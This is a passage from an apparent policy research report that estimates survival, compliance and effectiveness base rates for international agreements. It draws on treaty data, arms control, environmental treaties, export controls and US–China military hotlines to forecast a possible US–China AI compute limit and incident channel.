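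The draft illustrates the gap with a typical case, a defence agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan. It gives two pairs of figures for the chance that such an agreement breaks down: 0.14 for a treaty against 0.4 for an executive agreement, and 0.15 against 0.5. The draft describes both pairs as probabilities, but the second pair appears to consist of cumulative hazards, which are yearly hazards added together. A cumulative hazard H converts into a probability as follows:

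P(ended) = 1 − e^(−H)

Putting 0.15 and 0.5 into this formula gives 14% and 39%, which match the first pair. A forecaster should therefore estimate that about 14% of such treaties and 40% of such executive agreements end within the thirty-year period. Dividing the cumulative hazards by thirty gives about 0.5% a year for treaties and 1.7% for executive agreements, so the hazard for treaties is about 70% lower.

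Nyarko's summary of the published article on the publisher's blog, Cambridge University Press' *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019), covers the same 7,966 agreements and again concludes that treaties are more durable than executive agreements. Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko, "Giving the Treaty a Purpose"*, highlights the article's further finding that executive agreements Congress approves after negotiators have finished the text may last about as long as treaties, while those that rely on authority granted in advance tend to end sooner. If so, having legislators vote on the particular agreement may matter more for durability than having two-thirds of the Senate approve it.

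Nyarko still found the gap after controlling for the subject, the partner country and the president, and after dropping the shortest-lived 10% of executive agreements. But none of these tests answers Koremenos's objection, because they don't account for how long the parties meant an agreement to last. Koremenos drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the UN register. Among the 76 that involved the United States, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed duration. Planned expiry therefore probably explains part of the gap, and perhaps most of it.

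The compute limit would be a treaty, so the 0.5% figure seems the better fit, but the estimate for a defence treaty relies heavily on how treaties performed in other fields. Only 1% of the defence agreements in Nyarko's data are treaties, compared with 94% of the extradition agreements, and extradition treaties rarely require a government to give up a strategic advantage.

### Allies in wartime

The Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) project lists 745 formal military alliances between 1815 and 2016. Leeds and Savun took their 304 bilateral alliances from it. ATOP records what each ally promised, so researchers can compare the promise with what the ally did when a war broke out. It leaves out partnerships with no written promise.

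Estimates of how often allies keep these promises vary widely. In 1980 the political scientist Alan Sabrosky put the figure at 27%. In 2000 Brett Ashley Leeds, Andrew Long and Sara McLaughlin Mitchell checked what each treaty required in the war at hand. A promise to help against one country, for example, doesn't apply to a war with another. They found that allies had honoured about 75% of their commitments in wars between 1816 and 1944. In 2018 Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the period to 2003 and got about 50% overall: 66% before 1945 and 22% afterwards.

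These figures cover only alliances that were tested by war, which are a biased sample of all alliances. Attackers will tend to avoid countries whose allies look certain to fight. As an invented example, suppose there are 80 firm alliances, whose members would help 90% of the time, and 20 weak ones, whose members would help 20% of the time. If attackers test ten of each, allies honour 11 of the 20 commitments, or 55%. If attackers tested all 100, the figure would be 76%. The same bias could account for some of the fall after 1945, if nuclear weapons and large standing alliances discouraged attacks on the best-protected countries.

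A wartime rate is also not a yearly hazard. To convert it, the forecaster multiplies it by the chance that a test occurs:

P(broken promise in a year) = P(test in that year) × P(ally fails the test)

If a war tests an alliance in 4% of years (an invented figure) and allies fail half of these tests, the yearly chance of a broken promise is 2%. This calculation suits the incident channel, because a channel can stay open for years and then go unanswered in its first real emergency. But it would measure compliance, and the question proposed for the channel is only whether it is operating.

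### Why the rates can't be compared directly

Even when the datasets describe the same event, they weight it differently. One member might leave a 30-member treaty after ten years while the other 29 continue to year twenty, but the same departure from a two-member treaty would end it.

| Measure (invented example) | 30 members | 2 members |
|---|---|---|
| Exits per ratification | 1/30 = 3.3% | 1/2 = 50% |
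| Exits per membership-year | 1/590 = 0.17% | 1/20 = 5% |
| Endings per agreement-year | 0/20 = 0% | 1/10 = 10% |

The number of exits per ratification doesn't account for the length of observation, so it tends to rise the longer researchers observe the treaties. Exits per membership-year gives the chance that a particular government leaves in the next year. Endings per agreement-year gives the chance that the whole agreement ends, which is the measure required for both running cases.

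A forecaster can convert a membership rate into an agreement rate for a two-party treaty. If each party has an independent yearly chance m of leaving, the treaty's yearly hazard is 1 − (1 − m)², or about 2m. Schmidt's rate of 0.03% would then give a US–China treaty a hazard of 0.06% and a 99.4% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 88% at Nyarko's rate. The 99.4% figure isn't credible, because Schmidt's rate excludes expiry, joint termination and silent abandonment, and comes from large treaties that usually stay in force after one government leaves.

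The table shows the yearly rates from this section beside those from Leeds and Savun's alliances.

| What ends | Yearly rate | Implied ten-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| One government's membership of a multilateral treaty, by unilateral exit (Schmidt) | 0.03%, assuming 25 years per membership | 99.7% |
| An international organisation (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni) | 1.0%, assuming 40 years per organisation | 91% |
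| A US agreement, for any reason (Nyarko) | 1.3% | 88% |
| A bilateral alliance, by violation (Leeds and Savun) | 2.7% | 76% |
| A bilateral alliance, for any reason (Leeds and Savun) | 6.7% | 50% |

For the compute limit, Nyarko's 1.3% is in the right unit and comes mostly from two-party agreements, but it is probably too low. Many of the agreements behind it are routine, such as sales of surplus American crops, and easy for both sides to keep. Alliances require more of their members, and they ended about five times as often. The base rate for the incident channel has to come from narrower sets of cases, because Schmidt, Nyarko and ATOP all leave out non-binding pledges.

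## How much do survival and compliance differ between kinds of agreement?

Pooled rates such as Nyarko's 1.3% a year combine extradition treaties with missile treaties. A forecaster can compare different kinds of agreement to see whether the subject matters. The four kinds relevant to the running cases are arms control agreements, environmental treaties, export controls and political commitments. Separating them makes the samples much smaller, and researchers have rarely measured survival, compliance and effectiveness for the same agreements.

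### Arms control

The Uppsala University database that Andersson Sundén and colleagues used is one of the broadest catalogues of arms control agreements. According to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*, a group led by Magnus Öberg released the first version in June 2024 and a larger one a year later. The database covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. Its six linked datasets include information on the weapons each agreement limits and how the parties check on each other.

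*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) sorts the 128 agreements by oversight. The largest group, nearly 40%, has no oversight. The rest let parties raise concerns without any binding procedure, require them to report on themselves, or give an independent body the right to inspect. Governments concluded 17 agreements of this last, strictest kind in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s.

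These figures describe what governments agreed to, and a survival rate would need a separate count of how many agreements ended. About two in five agreements have nobody checking compliance, so any compliance rate for arms control as a whole would be partly guesswork.

In *The Institutional Design of Arms Control*, a master's thesis, Budlong (2021) found that agreements without verification tended to last longer, as did those with at least one nuclear-armed member. This evidence is thin, but it contradicts Tefera and colleagues' argument that agreements without enforcement have nothing to slow their collapse. Agreements without inspections may last longer because they produce no proof of cheating, so no member has a public reason to leave. The Biological Weapons Convention would fit this pattern. Budlong treats longevity as a sign that members still find an agreement useful and makes no claim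 about whether they obey it.

*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) comes closer to measuring success. It covers 22 legally binding agreements between European rivals, from the peace treaties of 1919 to the Minsk agreements on Ukraine of 2015, but leaves out export controls and universal bans. Lippert scored each agreement from 0 to 1 based on how long it lasted, whether the parties still carry it out, and whether they went to war and why. Thirteen scored 1, five scored 0.4 or 0.6, and four scored 0.

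The average hides a sharp split. Some agreements cap a country's forces nationwide, for example by limiting its battleships or tanks. Others demilitarise a particular place, such as the Åland Islands in the Baltic. Regrouping Lippert's scores gives this pattern:

| Agreements in Lippert's study | Number | Scored as full successes |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime caps on the forces of rival great powers | 5 | 0 |
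| Other agreements with nationwide caps | 4 | 3 |
| Agreements without nationwide caps | 13 | 10 |

The compute limit would be a peacetime cap on rival great powers, so the top row is its nearest match. The five agreements in that row are the Washington and London naval treaties, the Anglo-German naval agreement of 1935, the INF treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Their average score is 0.28. Lippert also found that caps of this kind failed when the parties did not delegate monitoring or enforcement to an outside body, and none of the five agreements did so.

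An agreement can last a long time and still score below 1. The INF Treaty lasted 31 years but scored 0.6 because it ended in a dispute. The method also doesn't reliably distinguish similar cases. The Kosovo, Georgia and Minsk agreements had identical features in Lippert's coding, yet the first two scored 1 and Minsk scored 0. A recent agreement can also score well only because its members haven't had time to get into a dispute.

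The universal weapons treaties have a far better survival record. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took effect in 1970, and all but four states took part in it by September 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025). In the treaty's first 55 years, only North Korea announced that it was leaving. Members' time in the treaty adds up to very roughly 9,000 years, so one exit implies a yearly exit rate of about 0.01% per member. The usual total of 191 members still includes North Korea, because the other members have never formally decided whether it left.

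Compliance is also high across the treaty's membership as a whole. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites for the treaty, and its board has found six countries, or 3% of members, in breach of their inspection agreements: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Syria and Iran. But most of the other 97% never wanted nuclear weapons, so for them the treaty was shallow in the sense that Downs and colleagues use. The compliance rate must be much lower among governments that were tempted to seek nuclear weapons, but there is no agreed list of them.

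Detecting violations is also a problem. An Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and the IAEA then inspected and confirmed violations (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The agency can only report a breach, and the UN Security Council decides on any punishment.

Five states had nuclear weapons when governments signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and nine have them now. Of the four newcomers, only North Korea ever joined the treaty. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu estimated in 2016 that membership made governments less likely to seek nuclear weapons, even after accounting for the fact that governments uninterested in them were more willing to join.

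The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members, none of which left in its first 28 years. Members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, and inspectors had confirmed the destruction of all of it by July 2023. Russia and the United States both missed the final deadline of 2012. The total destroyed slightly overstates the treaty's effect, because in 1985 Congress had already ordered the destruction of most American stocks.

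Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, and in 2021 the other members suspended its voting rights. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of another, which the target cannot refuse, but no member did so for at least the first 25 years. A forecaster who counted only breaches found through these inspections would therefore count none in that period, despite Syria's violations.

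### Environmental treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the standard example of a treaty that worked. Every member of the United Nations belongs to it, and Earth.Org's *Lessons for COP30* credits it with phasing out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. Its incentives were unusual. Members restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that stayed out. The economist Scott Barrett considers that threat essential, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Substitutes also proved affordable, and rich members paid poorer ones to adopt them.

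Even this treaty had a serious breach. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising when they should have been falling, and a year later they traced much of the rise to eastern China. Emissions then dropped. Outsiders could detect the cheating by sampling the air, but they couldn't detect a secret training run that way.

The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to limit their greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012. Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen reported in 2016 that all 36 countries that took part throughout had complied. Nine of them had emitted more than their allowance and made up the difference by buying credits.

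Two countries are missing from the 36. The United States signed and never ratified. Canada had promised to cut emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, but they were well above that level when it announced in December 2011 that it would leave. Its environment minister said that staying in would mean spending about 14 billion Canadian dollars on credits. The exit took effect on 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the period ended. The compliance rate therefore depends on who counts:

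| Countries counted | Complied | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Those that took part throughout | 36 of 36 | 100% |
| Those that ratified, including Canada | 36 of 37 | 97% |
| Those that agreed to a target, including the United States | 36 of 38 | 95% |

None of these rates is strong evidence that the agreements had an effect. Russia, Ukraine and their neighbours met their Kyoto targets easily because their economies had collapsed after 1990. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr estimated in 2012 that a Kyoto target cut a country's domestic emissions by about 7% but didn't reduce its carbon footprint, which includes the emissions from making imported goods. Some production had moved to other countries. If a compute limit had only two members, AI development could likewise move to countries outside it.

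Kyoto also had a penalty on paper. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall plus 30% in the next period. It could avoid this by leaving the protocol, as Canada did, or by refusing a target for the next period, as Japan and Russia did. The amendment that created the second period entered into force on 31 December 2020, the day the period ended. The protocol is still in force but no longer sets any targets.

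The Paris Agreement, in force since November 2016, lets each government choose its own target and doesn't require it to meet that target. The binding duties are mostly procedural, and governments often neglect even those. Only 13 of 195 members submitted their new targets by the February 2025 deadline. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026 (*How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World*). The White House also announced in January that it would leave the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of both Kyoto and Paris (Jody Freeman and former US climate negotiator Sue Biniaz, Harvard's CleanLaw podcast, 2026).

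The whaling convention is the oldest of these treaties, in force since 1948. It has survived a reversal of its purpose, as its members set catch quotas for the industry until 1982, when they voted to stop commercial whaling. Norway objected, as the rules allow, and still hunts whales. Japan continued under an exemption for research, started a new Antarctic programme after the International Court of Justice ruled against the old one in 2014, and left the convention in 2019. The falsified Soviet catch figures left out about 180,000 whales. Whale populations have partly recovered since the ban, although falling demand for whale oil had already shrunk the industry.

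All four treaties are still formally in force after a combined 148 years or so. Because none has ended, the usual calculation gives a yearly hazard of zero, which is too confident. We can instead ask how high the hazard could be before seeing no endings became surprising. With a yearly hazard of h, the chance of no endings is (1 − h)^148, which falls to 5% when h is about 2%. These treaties are therefore consistent with any yearly hazard from zero to about 2%. The true rate for environmental treaties is probably towards the top of that range or above it, because people remember the treaties that lasted.

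### Export controls

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in Paris around the start of 1950. Its members, the United States and its allies, agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and later China. It had no founding treaty, and each government licensed its own exporters. Members often argued about exceptions. In the early 1980s, in the best-known breach, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg sold the Soviet Union milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. CoCom closed in March 1994 because the Cold War was over.

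CoCom's direct successor is the Wassenaar Arrangement, which has covered conventional arms and dual-use goods (civilian products with military uses) since 1996. Three narrower groups started while CoCom still existed. The Nuclear Suppliers Group first met in 1975, after India tested a nuclear device. The Australia Group has covered chemical and biological materials since 1985, and the Missile Technology Control Regime has covered missiles and drones since 1987. All four rest on political commitments and decide by consensus.

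The four were still operating in 2025. They and CoCom had by then existed for a combined total of about 200 years, and only CoCom had ended, which gives a hazard of 0.5% a year and a ten-year survival rate of 95%. One ending is very little evidence, so the 95% confidence interval for the annual hazard is wide, from about 0.01% to 2.8%, and ten-year survival could be as low as about 75%. CoCom's closure was also more like the completion of its purpose than a failure.

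These groups' survival is weak evidence that they still do their job. Russia belongs to all of them except the Australia Group, and Wasil and colleagues note that it has been accused of blocking updates to Wassenaar's control lists. In 2024 several other members, including the United States, Britain and Japan, worked around it by introducing similar national controls on quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment. In 2025 the European Union added such items to its own list without waiting for consensus.

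The missile regime has loosened in a different way. Its members are supposed to refuse most exports of the largest missiles and drones. In September 2025 the US government announced that it would review sales of large drones as though they were ordinary military aircraft, which makes approval easier. The United States changed how it interprets the rules without leaving the regime, so a count of exits would miss the change.

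Export controls have no usable compliance rate. Governments keep most licensing decisions confidential, and the rules let each member decide for itself, so it is hard to say what would count as a breach. The controls' effectiveness is just as uncertain, because the only sign that a control worked is that a sale didn't happen.

For the agreements still running, membership matters as much as the record. CoCom was a club of allies acting against a rival, and China belongs to only one of the four current groups, the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The long life of these arrangements is decent evidence that a non-binding agreement can last for decades when officials meet regularly, but much weaker evidence about an agreement between the two rivals.

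### Political commitments

The best-known scores for non-binding pledges come from two research groups at the University of Toronto, which follow the G7 club of rich democracies and the larger G20. Leaders may make several hundred promises at one summit. The researchers pick about twenty and check what each member did about them before the next summit. A member gets +1 for full compliance, 0 for partial compliance or work in progress, and −1 for doing nothing or the opposite. If s is the average, the published percentage is

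compliance = (s + 1) / 2 × 100%

Over the years the averages have been around 75% for the G7 and 70% for the G20.

These percentages are easy to misread because partial compliance counts as half. In an invented example with 20 members, nine comply fully, eight partly and three not at all. Then s is (9 − 3)/20, or 0.3, and the published score is 65%, though only 45% of members complied fully. If every member complied partly, the score would be 50%.

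Stricter grading gives much lower figures. The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels compared the economic promises of the summits of 1975–1989 with what governments achieved, and scored them at about a third. The two scores cover different periods and promises, so summit pledges may have become easier to keep or governments more diligent. But much of the gap is probably because one score measures effort and the other measures results.

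Neither score accounts for what a government would have done without the promise. A government gets full marks for a policy it had already planned, and officials who draft a summit text know which policies are already planned. The scores also cover only about a year, so they don't measure whether anyone remembers the promise after five years, which a forecaster needs to know for the incident channel.

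The one comparable figure for AI comes from an assessment, cited by Andersson Sundén and colleagues, that found average compliance of 53% with the voluntary commitments AI companies made to the White House. This score is better evidence about corporate promises than about a channel between two states.

### Do treaties change behaviour?

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, is the broadest attempt to compare effectiveness across subjects. They looked for every quantitative study of a treaty with more than two parties. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies, according to Hoffman in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 reported enough detail to combine statistically, according to his co-author Mathieu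 Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, and the analysis covered 53 treaties.

The studies measured different things, from trade flows to torture. To combine them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of the estimate's uncertainty). The team had planned the comparisons by subject and by enforcement in advance, in the protocol *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, so it is less likely that they picked those comparisons because the results were striking.

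Treaties on trade and finance had clear effects in the intended direction. The team found no significant effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman add that some treaties may have done harm. Their worst case is the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies associated with more child labour. Treaties from smaller negotiations tended to do better.

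Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature that went with larger effects. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. This is probably the most quoted result, and it has a very narrow base. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the breakdown:

| Subject | Treaties | With enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 |
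| Environment | 5 | 2 |
| Human rights, humanitarian, maritime and security | 28 | 0 |

The finding therefore rests on two environmental treaties out of 33. No security treaty in the sample had enforcement, so the study can't show how enforcement would affect one.

The null results are also weaker than the title suggests. Poirier and Hoffman write that many of these treaties have either failed or had too little rigorous study. With only five environmental treaties, the failure to find an effect could easily be due to a lack of data. Some coverage also made the sample seem far larger than it was. *Lessons for COP30* describes an analysis of 250,000 agreements, but that figure is the team's estimate of how many treaties exist.

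The Z-statistic may also make trade agreements look more effective relative to other treaties. Standard errors shrink as data accumulate, so the same effect produces a larger Z in a larger dataset. Suppose two treaties each improve their outcome by 2%. With 500 observations, the standard error might be 2%, giving a Z of 1, which is not significant. With 50,000 observations, it would be about 0.2%, giving a Z of 10. Economists have very large datasets on trade between pairs of countries, while human rights researchers often have one score per country per year. Economists still disagree about how much the World Trade Organization increases trade, and their estimates depend on the methods they use.

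Selection is a more basic problem. Even Simmons and Hopkins (2005) call it "very real" in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, their reply to von Stein, and pooling studies doesn't remove a bias that all of them share. Chilton and Posner (2018), in *Treaties and Human Rights*, warn that treaty membership and human rights records both change slowly, which can make unrelated trends look connected. The apparent harm from the children's convention could be such an illusion, especially since almost every country has joined it, leaving few for comparison.

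Treaty effects were largest when researchers measured them from signature, smaller from ratification and absent from entry into force. Hoffman takes this to mean that negotiation itself changes behaviour. Governments may also start complying before they ratify, as they did with the Montreal Protocol. A study that measures effects from entry into force would then miss the change.

The study gives forecasters good reason not to assume that a surviving treaty has any effect. It doesn't provide a survival rate, and it excludes two-party treaties and non-binding pledges, so neither running case would have qualified.

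### The families side by side

The table collects the best available figures. "Weak" marks a figure that depends on a few cases or a generous definition, and "empty" marks a cell with no usable figure.

| Family | Survival | Compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peacetime caps on rival great powers | 3 of 5 lasted ten years (weak) | Empty | 0 of 5 full successes (weak: the score also counts duration and war) |
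| Universal weapons treaties (NPT and chemical weapons) | 2 of 2 in force | 97% of NPT members never found in breach (weak: detected breaches only) | All declared chemical weapons destroyed; NPT probably slowed the spread (weak) |
| Environmental treaties | 4 of 4 in force (weak: famous cases) | Kyoto 95–100%; 7% of Paris targets on time (weak) | Large for Montreal, little or none for Kyoto (weak) |
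| Export controls | 0.5% yearly hazard (weak: one ending) | Empty | Empty |
| G7 and G20 pledges | Empty | About 75% and 70% (weak: half marks for partial compliance) | Empty |

Much of the table's range, from 0% to 100%, comes from the definitions used. Kyoto alone covers most of that range, depending on the definition. It had full formal survival and compliance of at least 95%, but no clear effect on carbon footprints.

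Applying the same test to every family of agreements can help separate real differences from differences in definition. The next table shows whether each agreement was still in force ten years after it began, and whether it had also kept all its major parties, since losing one would end a two-party treaty.

| Family | In force after ten years | In force with all major parties |
|---|---|---|
| Peacetime caps on rival great powers | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
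| Universal weapons treaties | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Environmental treaties | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Export controls | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

On the first question, the range narrows to 60–100%. On the second, environmental treaties no longer do better than arms control treaties, because Canada left Kyoto and the United States left Paris. The whaling convention narrowly passes, because Norway and the Netherlands left in its eleventh year. Much of environmental treaties' apparent durability therefore comes from having many members.

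The only remaining gap is between export controls and the other two families, and chance could explain some of it. Two of the five caps on rivals failed, compared with none of the five export control groups. If the two families were equally durable, two failures among these ten would both be caps about 22% of the time.

There is good reason to think some of the gap is real, though. An export control group demands little of its members, since each controls its own licences and can reinterpret an inconvenient rule, so they have almost no reason to leave. A cap on rivals' forces burdens both sides every year, and each worries that the other will gain by cheating. Kyoto also imposed a burden, and the countries facing the largest bills stayed out or left. Montreal required large changes too, but it made staying out expensive and helped poorer members pay.

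The compute limit would burden its members much as the naval treaties and Kyoto did, so the 50–60% in the second column is a more sensible starting range for it than the near-perfect record of export controls. The incident channel would be as easy to keep as an export control group, but it would lack the regular meetings and mostly friendly members of those groups. The G7 and G20 scores can't make up for these differences, because they measure a year's effort toward keeping a promise, while the channel's forecast depends on whether anyone still answers it in 2031.

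## Is a US–China deal more like a superpower treaty or a multilateral one?

Kyoto and the Paris Agreement outlasted the exit of major members, but a US–China agreement would end if either party left. The survival rate of treaties with many members may therefore be of little use in forecasting how long a US–China agreement would last, even if American and Chinese leaders keep their promises as reliably as other leaders do.

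### How the number of parties changes survival

Suppose, for illustration, that each party to an agreement has a 3% chance of leaving in any year, whatever the others do. The chance that one party stays for ten years is 0.97^10, or about 74%. A two-party agreement lasts ten years only if both parties stay, and the chance of that is 0.97^20, or about 54%. A treaty with 100 members would lose about three in the first year and 26 over the decade, but it would continue with the other 74.

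If m is each party's yearly chance of leaving and n is the number of parties, the chance that nobody leaves within t years is

P(nobody leaves) = (1 − m)^(n × t)

The table applies this to agreements of different sizes. It assumes that an agreement with more than two parties continues as long as at least three remain, the usual minimum for an international organisation.

| Parties (3% yearly exit rate, invented) | Nobody leaves in ten years | Agreement continues for ten years |
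|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 22% | 88% |
| 10 | 5% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | Practically 0% | Practically 100% |

The members are equally reliable in every row, so the long life of a large treaty is weak evidence that its members keep their commitments.

These figures assume that governments decide independently, which they often don't. If both parties to a two-party agreement always left in the same year, they would share a single 3% annual risk, and the agreement's chance of lasting ten years would rise to 74%. If all 100 members of the large treaty left together, its chance would fall to 74% too. Real agreements lie somewhere between members deciding independently and all leaving together.

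### When withdrawals close an organisation

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) tested whether exits end cooperation among larger groups in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* Of the 532 organisations they followed from 1909 to 2014, 136 died, a rate of about 0.7% a year. (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's count of dead organisations is higher partly because it includes those that were replaced by a successor.) Only 7% of the 136 deaths came after a member had withdrawn.

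Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas then compared organisations with and without a recent withdrawal, controlling for size, region and subject. Neither withdrawals in general nor the number of members leaving had a statistically significant effect on the risk of death. However, they estimate that the hazard of death in the year after a withdrawal is 1.6 times the normal level, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 6, so a large effect is still possible.

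The departure of a founding member did raise the hazard, by a factor of about five, with an interval from 1.4 to 20. The result is fragile, because it loses significance if time is measured from when the exit takes effect instead of when the government announces it. It also probably rests on very few deaths, since 74 withdrawals by founders at five times the normal hazard would produce only two or three deaths in a year. Founders may also leave because an organisation is already failing. Several left the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, shortly before it dissolved, but the end of the Cold War explains both the departures and the dissolution.

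More surprisingly, organisations seemed to survive better after an economically powerful member left. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the remaining members unite or carry out reforms, and that the powerful state often returns. The United States left 12 organisations between 1919 and 2011, none of which died, and it later rejoined six. But the statistical estimate deserves little weight. It implies that death in the year after such an exit is practically impossible, which is what this kind of model produces when a group contains no deaths. With only 100 such withdrawals, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing no deaths in the following year even at the normal hazard.

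The individual cases are more useful for forecasting an AI agreement. When the United States left the UN's industrial development agency in the 1990s, the agency lost a quarter of its budget but cut its staff and continued. The International Bauxite Association, a group of countries producing aluminium ore, collapsed within a few years of losing Australia, which mined 30% of the world's bauxite. A development agency's remaining members can still run projects, but a group of producers can't manage a market without its largest member.

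Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's study excludes the cases that most resemble a US–China deal. It leaves out two-party agreements, as does their count of withdrawals. They also removed two small organisations that, by definition, ended when their members left. One was CENTO, a Cold War alliance that closed in 1979 after Iran, Pakistan and Turkey withdrew and Britain was the only member remaining.

### Reciprocity and reputation

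Both running cases belong in the two-party class because of their legal form, but there are other good reasons to put them there. Two governments can bargain directly over what each most wants from the other. They can also enforce the agreement through reciprocity. If China exceeded a compute cap, the United States could exceed it too, and that threat might keep both countries under the cap. In a treaty with 100 members, such retaliation would also hurt the 98 that had complied. Two rivals can also concentrate their intelligence services on each other, which gives each a better chance of catching the other cheating. But these same features make the agreement fragile, since one mistaken accusation could start a round of retaliation that ends it.

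The argument for the multilateral class relies mainly on reputation. A government that leaves a large treaty disappoints many partners at once, and Schmidt's finding that these partners ratify fewer later treaties with it suggests that the damage lasts. Leaving a two-party treaty directly offends only one government, which may already be hostile. Multilateral treaties also have a practical advantage, because they survive a member's departure and the member can rejoin.

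Mutual detection may be harder for AI than for missiles. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. Inspectors checking a rival's AI would therefore have to look deep into its military and commercial secrets. A compute limit partly avoids this problem because it applies to every large training run regardless of purpose, but inspectors would still learn where a rival keeps its chips and how heavily it uses them.

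Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies, which would set standards that make military systems recognisable. Companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. The proposal falls between a superpower treaty and a multilateral one, because it could have many participants but would depend on the few that lead the field.

### Counting the parties that matter

American and Chinese developers make nearly all of the most capable AI models. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in its database of AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. If either country left a worldwide compute treaty, the other would have little reason to keep complying, however many members remained. The treaty might remain in force, as the Kyoto Protocol has, but it would no longer limit frontier AI.

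The number to use in the formula is therefore the number of parties whose exit would end the agreement in practice, which can be far smaller than the number that signed. Call it k. Outsiders add a separate risk, because they may catch up and make the limit pointless. If o is the yearly chance of that, then

S(t) = [(1 − m)^k × (1 − o)]^t

With k = 2 and the same invented 3% exit rate, ten-year survival is 54% if outsiders pose no risk and 33% if they pose a 5% yearly risk. If wider membership brought in most potential rivals and cut that risk to 1%, survival would be 49%. Adding members can't raise it above 54% unless it also makes the two main parties less likely to leave. If the damage to their reputations from leaving a worldwide treaty lowered their exit rate to 2%, survival would reach 60%, with the outsider risk still at 1%.

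The exit rate for a compute limit should therefore come from two-party agreements, adjusted for wider membership. The two-party class fits the incident channel even better, because outsiders can neither replace the channel nor do much to undermine it. However, much of the evidence on security agreements between two rivals comes from the United States and Russia, and may be particular to those two governments. This makes agreements between the United States and China a natural third class.

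### Military talks and a hotline

The US and Chinese defence ministers signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement in Beijing in January 1998. The text, published in "The World and Japan" Database as *Agreement Between the Department of Defense of the United States of America* (1998), commits the two militaries to little more than annual meetings and working groups on safety at sea and in the air. It has no expiry date, and either side can end it on three months' notice. Kan (2014) points out in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a report for Congress, that the agreement arranged discussions but no way to communicate during a crisis.

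This gap mattered in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 reconnaissance plane, which landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. According to Kan, the Chinese foreign ministry and military would not answer or return the US ambassador's calls just after the collision.

The meetings have stopped and restarted several times. None took place in 2007, and Chinese officers did not attend an online session in December 2020. The clearest break came on 5 August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022), China cancelled the maritime meetings, talks between regional commanders and talks on defence policy. All three were due to resume after Biden and Xi met in California 15 months later, according to the White House's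 *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023).

U.S. and Chinese officers resumed operational safety talks in Honolulu in April 2024, their first since December 2021 (VOV's *US, China resume negotiations on operational safety*). They held a full annual session in Qingdao that November (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, 2024). The meetings have continued, with a working group in Honolulu in May 2026 and an annual session in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where the two sides agreed on an agenda for 2027 (Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold military maritime consultative agreement working group meeting*, 2026).

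The agreement has therefore formally survived for almost 29 years. A test of continued participation gives less consistent results. If the test required a meeting within the previous twelve months, the agreement would have failed on its tenth anniversary in January 2008, passed five weeks later when the annual meetings resumed, and failed again on its 25th anniversary.

The defence hotline is a closer precedent for the AI incident channel. The Pentagon formally proposed it in February 2004, China agreed in principle in November 2007, and the two sides signed an agreement in February 2008. An American admiral used it that May to discuss earthquake relief. But when Chinese ships harassed an American surveillance ship in March 2009, the US defence secretary didn't use it. According to Kan, China didn't agree to use the line until May 2011, more than three years after the signing. By 2013 officials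 were using it for routine calls, but China's defence minister declined a call in February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

### Cyber theft, trade and nuclear weapons

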